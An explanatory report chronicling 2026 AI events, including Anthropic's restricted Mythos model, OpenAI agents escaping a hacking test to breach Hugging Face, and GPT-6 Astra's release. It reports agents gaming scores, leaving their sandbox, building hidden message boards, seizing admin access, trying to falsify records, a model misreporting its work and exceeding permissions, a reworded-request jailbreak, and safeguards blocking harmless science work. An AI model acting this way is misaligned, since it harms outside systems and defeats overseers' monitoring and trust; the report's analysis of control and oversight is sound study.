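On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to sell to the general public. Anthropic said the model could find and exploit security flaws in software better than all but the most skilled people. It attributes this ability to the model's general skill at programming and reasoning, which is what customers pay for. The ability was therefore harder to remove than flattery, which OpenAI could reduce without making its models worse at their work.

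### What the model could do

Attackers particularly value zero-day flaws, which a program's developers do not know about and so have not fixed. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that it had used the model to find thousands of them in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model found nearly all of them without human guidance. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

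Anthropic described only flaws that developers had already fixed. For many other flaws, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a text. Anthropic can use the hash to prove later that it had already written the text. Outsiders could check only some of the claims in April, but the hashes made it harder for Anthropic to invent the rest.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body with no commercial interest in the model, tested it independently that month. One test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. The model completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had done so even once. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so the result does not show that the model could break into a well-guarded company.

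In June Senator Mark Warner said the general who leads the National Security Agency had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours during an authorised test. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* notes that the agency has published no statement, so the claim rests on Warner's recollection of a private briefing. The story also helped Warner's case for earlier government testing of AI models.

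Anthropic wrote in the model's *System Card* (2026), which reports its test results, that the decision to hold the model back did not stem from the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The company judged that the risk of catastrophe would be low even if it sold the model to everyone. The policy's main concerns were chemical and biological weapons, models that act against their makers' wishes, and AI that greatly speeds up research. Anthropic's executives therefore acted on a danger that their own rules did not cover. This counts in their favour, but they had published no test that the model would have to pass before a wider release.

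### Training and internal use

Anthropic had been working on the model for months before announcing it. In February, during reinforcement learning, staff noticed signs of reward hacking. The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that never mentioned one, presumably because such notes had raised its score elsewhere. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to raise a score meant to reward honesty. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company restored a copy of the weights from before the model had learned these habits, changed the tasks and resumed training. It lost three days of training as a result.

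A later experiment suggests that the three days were worthwhile. Anthropic deliberately trained another model on 80 sets of tasks that it knew models could cheat on. In simulations, this model escaped from its isolated environment and attacked outside systems to get a better score. It had not behaved as badly before this training. The simulations involved no real systems, so they show that the model had this tendency but not how often it would cause harm.

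The February reversal dealt with only one of the faults in the training. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises another, which let the scoring system see the model's written reasoning in about 8 per cent of Mythos Preview's training episodes. Staff read that reasoning for signs of bad intentions, and a model that learns to write reasoning that scores well may also learn to leave out whatever would alarm them. Anthropic had already made a smaller version of the mistake with Claude Opus 4.6, the model before Mythos Preview. In April the company stopped changing its training tasks for about a month and rebuilt the system that produced them. It found problems in more than a tenth of the tasks then in use.

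On 24 February Anthropic opened an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its staff for general use, after a 24-hour review to check that the model would not damage the company's own systems. It had never before put a model through such a review before internal release. Its latest public risk report covered models only up to Opus 4.6, so employees were using a much more capable model than any the report had assessed.

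Anthropic discovered some problems only through this use. It reported that in rare cases its models took actions they clearly should not have taken and, more rarely still, seemed to hide what they had done. It also admitted finding oversights late in its testing that could have led it to underestimate the model's capabilities. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published with the announcement, put the risk of serious harm from the model's own actions at "very low, but higher than for previous models".

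Anthropic had also called Mythos Preview its best-behaved model so far. It explained the apparent contradiction by comparing the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a beginner but takes clients to more dangerous places. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* objects that climbers choose to take that risk, whereas the public is more like passengers on an aeroplane with AI for an engine. The objection is fair, because nobody outside Anthropic had agreed to the internal use.

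The model also made the company a more attractive target for thieves. In early April Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to protect its systems, moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Product teams stopped developing most new features, and most teams did not return to their usual work until early summer. This was probably one of the larger burdens of keeping the model, though Anthropic's growing use of other AI agents would have required some of the work anyway.

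### Project Glasswing

Anthropic offered the model to organisations that maintain important software, on condition that they use it only for cybersecurity. It called the programme Project Glasswing. The 11 launch partners included Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports free software. More than 40 other organisations also got access. Some partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

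Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage, an average of roughly $2 million for each organisation, and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. After the free usage ran out, participants would pay $25 for every million tokens (fragments of words) they sent to the model and $125 for every million it generated.

Anthropic limited access to give defenders a head start, because it expected other developers to build similar models soon. A head start helps only if people fix flaws faster than attackers find them. IBTimes UK reports that Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May, when the programme had grown to about 200 organisations in 15 countries. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser. That is better evidence of the model's value than Anthropic's total, because Mozilla's engineers had to confirm each problem before they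 could fix it.

Anthropic's choice of partners favoured some of the world's richest companies. These companies make or run much of the software everyone else uses, so fixing their products protects many people who never had access to the model. But a hospital with its own ageing software got little direct help, and the partners gained early experience with a tool their smaller competitors could not buy. If the aim was to protect the public, the best test of the programme is how quickly the fixes reached ordinary users, which is harder to measure than the number of flaws found.

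### Danger, computing capacity or publicity

Critics could cite GPT-2, whose paper Dario Amodei co-wrote, as a reason to treat the announcement as hype. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of the model, which could write fairly convincing paragraphs, because it feared that people would use it for fake news and spam. It published a much smaller version instead, and some researchers accused it of exaggerating the danger to get attention. OpenAI then published larger versions in stages and the full model that November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduate students had copied the model, using about $50,000 worth of computing.

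OpenAI's fear about GPT-2 turned out to be exaggerated, and the delay did not stop others from building a similar model. But nobody could have been sure of this in February 2019, and OpenAI gave up little by waiting nine months because it was not selling the model. The episode is a good reason to ask for evidence when a company calls its own product dangerous, but it provides little evidence about whether a much more capable model is safe.

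Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos* that OpenAI was reasonably guarding against an unknown danger in 2019, while Anthropic had found a specific one. He writes that selling Mythos Preview to anyone with a credit card would have given attackers new ways into essentially all software. That claim is probably too strong, since finding a flaw is only part of a successful attack and the British test had no defenders. But Mozilla's repairs and the institute's results are the kind of evidence that OpenAI lacked, and they do not depend on Anthropic's own claims.

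Anthropic certainly benefited from the publicity, but the danger could still have been real. Publicity explains the announcement better than it explains the restriction. Anthropic held back its first Claude in 2022 without a public campaign, and it could have kept quiet about Mythos Preview too. But it could hardly have worked with more than 50 organisations in secret, and software developers needed to know that they would soon have far more flaws to fix.

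Anthropic may also have lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone. It wrote in the system card that it had held the model back "largely" because of its cyber abilities, so there may have been other reasons. The model's high price also suggests that it was expensive to run, although Anthropic could have charged as much because nobody else sold anything comparable. Anthropic was still willing to give away $100 million of usage, which at its own prices would pay for 800 billion output tokens. That is a lot of computing, but far less than millions of customers would use.

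Even if Anthropic was short of capacity, its security reason for limiting access could still be true, but the limit would have cost it less because it could not have served the extra customers anyway. Without figures for its spare capacity in April, nobody outside the company can say how much revenue it gave up.

### One model, two products

On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners. Both use the same underlying model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Fable 5 passes certain requests for help with cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. It does the same with some requests that could help someone distil the model, which protects Anthropic's business as well as the public.

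Anthropic had said in April that it did not plan to release Mythos Preview but hoped eventually to offer models of that class widely. Its head of product management, Dianne Penn, told Fortune (2026) that the company now felt more confident in its safeguards. Before the launch, government testers, private firms and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to bypass them. None found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting many kinds of forbidden help from a model. Anthropic warned that someone would probably find one eventually, so it also kept customers' data for 30 days to detect and study attacks. Some customers disliked this policy.

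The safeguards also blocked a lot of harmless work. Anthropic later explained that it had started with a very broad filter on biology because a more precise one would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Customers got the model sooner as a result, but some scientists got answers from a weaker one. Two days after the launch, Fortune reported that AI researchers also objected to a safeguard that Anthropic had described deep inside a 319-page document.

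Mythos 5 ran without the cyber safeguards, and vetting its users could not prevent the model itself from taking unauthorised actions. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which testers had deliberately given it access. At the end of August, almost 12 weeks after the launch, Anthropic was still working on rules for how partners should contain and monitor the model. Finishing those rules before giving partners access would have been safer.

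### Who suspended Fable 5

At 5.21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including its foreign employees. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

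The Commerce Department's order let Americans keep using both models, but it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore suspended both models for everyone, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Amazon seems to have set off the events that led to the order. IBTimes UK, citing Fortune, reports that Amazon researchers got a Mythos-class model to describe restricted attack methods, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the matter to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Amazon was a Glasswing partner and sold Anthropic's models through its cloud business. It also develops its own models, so it had reasons both to want Anthropic to succeed and to welcome a competitor's difficulties.

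The White House had first asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. According to Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #2*, Amodei tried to explain that there was nothing to fix, and the government imposed the export controls when Anthropic kept the model on sale. Citing Politico, Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) also reports that Amodei resisted such a request. Relations were already bad. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare.

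US officials said they feared that hostile users could get round Fable 5's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic replied that the government's letter had given no details and that the demonstration it had seen involved a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without any trick. Anthropic also argued that if the government recalled every model with a weakness this narrow, no company could launch a new model.

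At least one outside expert, the security specialist Katie Moussouris, agreed with Anthropic. In an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026), she said that, in the report behind the order, Fable 5 had refused to review deliberately insecure code but had complied when testers reworded the request as a repair. She called this "the model working as intended" for defence, and said Anthropic was not paying her. The public evidence favours Anthropic, but most of it comes from the company or people sympathetic to it. The results Amazon's researchers reportedly obtained also sound more serious than Anthropic's description of them.

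Anthropic's warnings in April may have made the officials' reaction more likely. The company had said publicly that this class of model was too dangerous for general use, and nine weeks later it was selling one to the public behind filters it admitted were imperfect. Security specialists could judge whether a particular bypass mattered, but an official with only a few days and Anthropic's warnings to go on might reasonably have been alarmed, though that does not justify an order without a stated reason.

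The government eased the restrictions in late June, letting Anthropic provide Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and customers got Fable 5 back the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments. According to Bove, Anthropic would give federal officials its most advanced models to test before release and work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for judging jailbreaks.

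Anthropic had argued that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law. The June order followed no such process. Mowshowitz thought the order was a serious mistake but saw one benefit in it, because it proved that a government could take a leading model off the market within hours, though with great economic and political harm. The earlier calculation for a company planning a release left out the loss it would suffer if a government stopped sales before any disaster had happened, on evidence the company considered trivial.

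### Whether the restriction paid

*I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October Amodei listed the restriction among nine decisions that had hurt Anthropic commercially. He said that Anthropic had Mythos-class models from February and had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting until June to release one generally. By October, Anthropic judged that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws.

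Amodei's figure of four months probably overstates the delay. Any company needs time to test a new model, and Anthropic took six weeks from the first internal use to the system card. If it had then sold Mythos Preview to everyone, customers would have had it about two months before they got Fable 5. Many of them presumably kept paying for Claude Opus in the meantime, so Anthropic lost only the difference in sales. Amodei was also answering a critic of Anthropic's safety record, which gave him a reason to stress the cost.

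The $100 million in free usage cost Anthropic less than $100 million, because the figure is based on its selling price, not on what it paid for the computing. Participants who kept using the model after their credits ran out paid two and a half times what Fable 5 later cost, according to *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article that gives Fable's price as $10 and $50 per million tokens. Restricting access also made it harder for competitors to distil the model, and Anthropic's staff could use it for more than three months before the public had anything comparable.

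The restriction did not put off investors, who valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, while outsiders could get Mythos Preview only through Glasswing. They were buying a share of a fast-growing business, so the valuation does not show that they rewarded its caution. But it does suggest that holding back a product can look like strength when the company can also show that the product works. The 18-day suspension was a clearer loss, because Anthropic had to withdraw a product that customers were already paying for, and investors saw that the government could force another withdrawal.

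Vetted access has since become a regular part of Anthropic's business. In October the company set up three levels of access for security professionals, with fewer blocks for those who qualify, and moved the Glasswing members into one of them. It has also kept selling both public and restricted versions, most recently Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. OpenAI adopted a similar arrangement for GPT-6 Astra in September.

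The restriction probably cost Anthropic some sales in the spring, though the prestige and new customers may have made up for them. The case is a better test of Anthropic's motives than its first Claude was, because by 2026 the company had paying customers who would certainly have bought a stronger model. But no competitor was yet selling the same ability, and a large attack carried out with Mythos Preview would have badly damaged Anthropic. The company may have restricted the model to protect others, but doing so also served its own interests.

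## The OpenAI research model that attacked Hugging Face, July 2026

Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, a group that studies how to safely use AI models that nobody can fully trust. In 2024 he argued that catching a model trying to escape might not persuade its developer to stop using it. He imagined a company whose models do nearly all of its research. A monitoring system finds that one copy has written code that would let it run out of the company's sight. The engineers who read the code are sure the model was trying to escape, but Shlegeris doubted that they could convince everyone else. Sceptics could call it another strange mistake, or say that the model was imitating science fiction from its training data. The models would also be doing enormously valuable work, and the company's leaders would expect rivals to catch up if they stopped.

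Redwood Research's *Catching AIs red-handed* calls it plausible that developers will shut a model down once they have caught it trying to escape. Its later post, *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option*, plans for developers who knowingly keep using a scheming model, one that secretly works against its makers. Redwood thinks such a developer might at least devote a much larger share of its resources to reducing the danger.

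In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. An agent is a copy of a model that works through a task on its own, using tools such as a command line. The model Shlegeris imagined was caught before it did any harm, whereas these agents got into another company's systems. But they were trying to cheat on a test, and no published evidence shows that they were trying to escape OpenAI's control.

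### Warnings that did not stop the tests

In May, OpenAI was accidentally giving some models tasks during training that they could not complete, because a file was missing or they could not reach the internet. On 8 May, an agent that could not open the documents it needed tried to break into a server that supplied agents with software. The attempt failed, but within days agents were leaving files on the server with requests for one another. By 26 May, some were using the server to reach the internet.

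OpenAI reported that an internal team saw some of this at about that time. The people who later had to decide whether testing could continue did not know what the agents' messages meant, or even that the message board existed. OpenAI has since acknowledged that weaknesses in how it responded to and shared early warnings contributed to the attack.

Meanwhile, training was making the problem worse, because agents could still score well with improperly obtained answers. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to its research model, it found that agents probed their surroundings more often as the run went on. If OpenAI had stopped in late May to find out how agents were getting online, it might have been able to restore an earlier copy of the weights, as Anthropic had done in February, losing three days.

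The next warning came on 27 June, when a security tool detected agents scanning the research network. Staff on duty traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test in which a model tries to break into pieces of software. They worked out that agents were using the software server as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network, but advised that the test did not need to stop. The activity may have looked less alarming than it was because the test was meant to produce hacking. Agents had taken administrator control of the server the day before.

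The agents' activity crashed the server late on 4 July. Security staff investigated the next day and found that agents had controlled it. They took it offline, removed the login details that agents had shared, and blocked the flaws they knew about. OpenAI told the server software's maker about the main flaw on 6 July and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet minutes after midnight Greenwich time on 8 July. The repair had also erased the message board, and agents had built a new one by the end of that day.

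Resuming the tests was the most damaging of these decisions. No customers were waiting for the research model, so a few more weeks without hacking tests would mainly have slowed OpenAI's own research. But the security team treated the episode as a break-in to be repaired, and its repair did fix the flaw it had found. Part of the evidence that agents would look for another way out came from what the other team had seen in May.

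### How OpenAI found out

Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was affected.

On 19 July an alarm went off at OpenAI because agents had attacked its own research systems and gained administrator access to a group of its computers. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face login details among the agents' stored files. On 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that some of these matched details it knew an attacker had taken, and told OpenAI that the name of one of OpenAI's servers appeared in Hugging Face's evidence. OpenAI therefore learned of the Hugging Face attack nine days after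 it began, while investigating a separate incident, though Hugging Face might soon have traced the attack to OpenAI anyway.

Shlegeris assumed that the monitoring would work and the argument would come afterwards. OpenAI had systems that checked models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct in many training runs and most internal coding, but not in these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, although it improved the monitors using what it learned from this attack. Alerts also help only if someone acts on them, and on 27 June staff received one and let the test continue. OpenAI's newer 30-minute rule for severe alerts addresses that weakness more directly.

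### Sealing one model and selling the other

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July. By 23 July it had shut down the work that used the research model and closely related models and restricted access to their weights. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. It moved the weights to restricted storage and removed the copies from their original locations. On 28 July it announced that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model from research access. It shut down one more version the next day, which suggests that it had needed more than a week to find everything it wanted to shut down.

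In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI called the model an "even more capable pre-release model", which made it sound like a coming product. A week later the company said it was an internal prototype that it had never intended to release. Fortune (2026) noted that the new description addressed concerns raised by the vagueness of the first.

If the later description is right, OpenAI lost no sales by sealing the model, because only a small number of employees had used it. It was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, so replacing it would probably not be unusually expensive. OpenAI had trained it to keep working for long periods and to cooperate with other agents. Those abilities are valuable, but the company still had the staff, methods and records to develop them again.

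GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released that month, was much more expensive to withdraw. One Sol agent used a method found by another agent to run code on a Hugging Face server. Another Sol agent copied part of a private dataset to a public page. Greenblatt (2026), summarising an outside investigation he took part in, estimates that Sol accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity. That figure depends partly on how many agents of each kind OpenAI was running, so it does not show how likely a single Sol agent was to join in.

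OpenAI treats the two models differently mainly because customers do not get Sol in the form it was testing. In the customer version, filters look for dangerous hacking requests, standing instructions tell the model to stay within its task, and an optional second model can review risky actions before they happen. OpenAI had switched most of this off for the test. It later ran ExploitGym with the software and instructions used in ChatGPT and found that the tendency to attack computers outside the task could fall more than a hundredfold. It also ran the reviewing model on records of the attack and reported that this model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

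These results make it reasonable to think that Sol was much safer in customers' hands than in the test. They are weaker evidence that nothing similar could happen there:

- OpenAI ran the experiments itself after the attack, called some of them preliminary, and did not name the model it had tested. The outside investigators had no mandate to check the safeguards.
- OpenAI recommends the reviewing model to customers but does not require it. Firms that build their own products on Sol also write their own instructions, so the hundredfold figure may not apply to them, though OpenAI's filters still should.
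- Customers run far more agents than the roughly 700 that joined the attack, so even a rare fault could appear somewhere. Most of their tasks have nothing to do with hacking, which should make the fault rarer still.

The argument from safeguards would also have applied to the research model. It too had run without them, and OpenAI could have put it behind the same filters and let its researchers continue their work. OpenAI had better reasons to seal it, because it had done most of the damage and its training had rewarded some of the behavior involved. But the model also earned no money, which made it easier to give up, so we cannot tell from this case whether the danger or the money mattered more to OpenAI. It would be a harder test if a best-selling model had done most of the damage.

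Shlegeris's prediction seems to fit the weeks before the attack better than the weeks after it. In late May and June, when only OpenAI had the evidence, staff saw agents breaking rules and let the work continue. In late July, nobody could dismiss the evidence, because another company had been attacked and had its own records. OpenAI then gave up the model mainly responsible within days, as Redwood had thought plausible. But OpenAI could easily do without that model, and it acted only after the public knew about the attack.

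On 19 July, agents using a different internal model regained administrator access to OpenAI's server with material the earlier agents had left behind. That model was from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next major product. OpenAI says that Astra took no part in the Hugging Face attack and that the two models differed in their later training, where much of a model's behaviour is formed. The company kept developing Astra under tighter controls.

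### The pause and the cost of monitoring

Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored more limited code execution, then considered each kind of work separately. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, also disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. A significant amount of work on Astra was still waiting for stricter security then.

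OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer. The company says it restarted the run on 28 August, after setting new safety and security requirements. That was 39 days after it had linked its agents to the attack. It ran smaller experiments in the meantime, so it did not stop developing new models altogether.

This was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety, Fortune (2026) reported. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". OpenAI had also found signs that Astra might reach the most dangerous level of hacking ability in its safety framework, so the attack cannot explain the whole delay. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the slowdown possibly the first public example of a leading laboratory slowing a model specifically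 over its hacking abilities. Anthropic had restricted the sale of Mythos Preview over its hacking abilities in April, but was still using the model internally.

OpenAI described great cost and delay but published no total. It estimated that its expanded monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing as the inference it monitors, meaning the computing spent on running models rather than adjusting their weights. The share varies considerably between kinds of work. If the monitored runs needed a hypothetical $1 billion of inference a year, monitoring them would cost $200 million every year. A two-week pause happens once, so monitoring may be the larger expense over time.

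The expense is presumably one reason OpenAI had not monitored everything before. In July its monitors covered the work it considered riskiest, mainly internal coding and major training runs. The company now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tests that use tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. For Astra, the requirement also covers every other use involving tools. This is close to the large shift of resources towards control that Redwood expected from a developer that does not stop.

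OpenAI paused without waiting for its rivals to do the same. But the two-week pause and the delay to its largest run were short compared with the year or so that some forecasters think a rival would need to catch up with a leader that stopped completely. OpenAI had also been planning to release Astra, and it would have needed to do some of the work it did during the pause before selling the model anyway.

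### What outsiders were allowed to examine

The attack gave researchers unusually detailed records of AI agents acting together without permission. OpenAI's report on it was 37 pages long, and a separate report by Redwood and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, was 91, according to Fortune (2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files.

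According to the reports, 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among the 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved. Within four hours, agents had worked out how the test generated its secret answers and could produce the right one for any task. They kept going because a published paper about the test indicated that an automated scorer would also check how they had found the answer. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so the agents could have submitted the answers at once. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for clues about the scorer.

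Because of these findings, OpenAI now trains models by rewarding them for recognising a broken task and stopping, and it is building exercises that teach agents to distrust instructions from strangers. OpenAI learned all this from records, after it had sealed the research model. The outside investigators could not run that model to test, for example, whether agents would have stopped if the instructions had said that the scorer checked only the answer.

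The investigators depended on OpenAI for almost everything else. OpenAI chose which dates and topics they could cover, excluding the training problems in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the safeguards and the company's response. It first planned for them to spend two days on its premises, then invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in their data, for six days in total. It gave them about 1,300 records of agents' work, which contained so much text that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI did not pay them but gave them about $400,000 worth of free access to its models.

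OpenAI could also remove any non-public information before publication. It limited the report to 30 excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while a private version had more than 100, so Wijk and colleagues paraphrased others. They say the report notes any other removal that was important to their conclusions. They also admit that they considered how the report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some drafting and editing decisions. They stand by their findings and praise OpenAI for sharing data readily.

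The investigators were unusually open about these limits, which makes their account of the agents' behaviour easier to trust. It closely matches OpenAI's account and includes findings unflattering to the company, such as the agents' attempts to falsify their records. But the report gives little evidence on whether OpenAI should have stopped the tests in June or whether Sol was safe to sell. The main evidence on both questions is OpenAI's account, which the investigators did not see before it was published.

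According to The Decoder, METR urged AI companies in late July to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the companies' own investigations. An investigator with a legal right to evidence, as a government agency might have, would not have to worry about whether the company would invite it back. But it would need a way to run a sealed model safely. Otherwise, sealing the model could hide evidence from the people judging the company.

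### Other companies' incidents and the political response

Tests at Anthropic and Meta also reached outside systems. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three organisations during tests since April, according to the Turkish news service Anadolu Agency. Anthropic blamed test environments that had been set up wrongly. In early August Meta said that a model it was developing had hacked another company's system after an outside testing firm made a similar mistake, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office. Those models reached the internet through access left open by mistake, while OpenAI's agents broke through controls that were working as designed. At all three companies, AI models attacked real systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Anthropic wrote at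 the end of August that it had halted outside hacking tests and paused some riskier training for several weeks. It kept selling Mythos 5 to its partners, much as OpenAI kept selling Sol.

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July made news around the world. Altman acknowledged "a significant security incident", and the headline of Fatimah (2026) was *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked OpenAI for its cooperation but said that no company could solve AI safety by "working in secret". According to Fortune (2026), his staff had first tried to defend themselves with another laboratory's model, but its safeguards, which were meant to stop attackers, got in the way, so they switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. OpenAI has since given Hugging Face access to its less restricted models for security work.

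Fortune also reported that OpenAI had publicly described another escape by the same unreleased model earlier that week, before it admitted the attack. OpenAI only linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face on 20 July, and it disclosed the link the next day. That is quick for a corporate security breach, probably partly because Hugging Face already had evidence pointing to OpenAI.

Lawmakers in Washington stepped up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill after the summer's disclosures. Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach. On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories. According to Axios, that investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the attack, though the attack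 has presumably given investigators more to ask about. California's lawsuit in November was a more direct consequence of the attack.

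## GPT-6 Astra released, GPT-6.1 Astra shelved, August to September 2026

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, two days after confirming that the model had reached the most dangerous level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. On 28 September it cancelled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because in tests the model misreported its own work and went beyond its permissions. OpenAI's rules were detailed about a model's capabilities but much vaguer about its behaviour, so their role in the release was clearer than their role in the cancellation.

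### What the Critical level requires

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. It describes two levels for each. A model at the High level significantly increases known risks of severe harm, while a model at the Critical level could create a threat with no real precedent. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

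A model reaches the Critical level in hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, important systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

OpenAI must have safeguards for a High model before releasing it. A Critical model needs them during development too, even if the company never intends to release it. In 2025 OpenAI set out safeguards only for the High level. For the Critical level, it promised to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

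This promise is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI can end the halt by writing the missing standard and having its own advisers and leaders judge that its safeguards meet it.

OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but Astra became Critical before the update was finished. The company was still rewriting the document on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI was therefore working out what a Critical model needed while preparing to sell one, which a safety framework is meant to prevent.

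The framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm this and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* presents the clause as a response to shifts in the industry. The clause is stricter than the usual argument that someone else will release the model anyway. But standards could still fall a long way if every company had such a clause and needed only to be a little safer than the most careless one.

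Rivals' models can also affect a decision less visibly. The Safety Advisory Group considers the risk those models already create when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI does not have to announce when this makes a difference. In its September posts about Astra, OpenAI relied on its own safeguards and did not invoke the clause about competitors.

### From "cannot rule out" to release

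In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. According to a White House official cited in Axios's *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, the company voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay the release.

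OpenAI stopped some but not all of Astra's development. It could argue that it had specified the necessary controls, so work that met them could continue. On a stricter reading, development should have stopped until OpenAI had written a full Critical standard. The framework is loose enough to support either reading, and OpenAI's own staff and leaders interpret it.

By 1 September OpenAI had better evidence of what Astra could do. In expert-led tests, the model built an attack on a well-defended web browser that let it run commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a particular file. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary account full control.

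Astra had scored 100 per cent on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training. OpenAI built a new test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code in web pages. During the test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. OpenAI concluded that the model was Critical and said it was telling V8's developers about both flaws.

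OpenAI released the model two days later with the most advanced hacking functions switched off for ordinary customers. A small group of testers got those functions first, and OpenAI planned to offer them more widely through Daybreak Blue, its programme for defenders. For everyone else, filters and monitors could interrupt a task that looked dangerous. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI expected this to block some legitimate security work and interrupt some tasks unrelated to security.

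### How good the evidence was

OpenAI had to show that criminals could not easily use Astra and that Astra would not attack anyone on its own. On the first point, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of requests designed to trick it into helping with hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor already on sale, refused 59 per cent.

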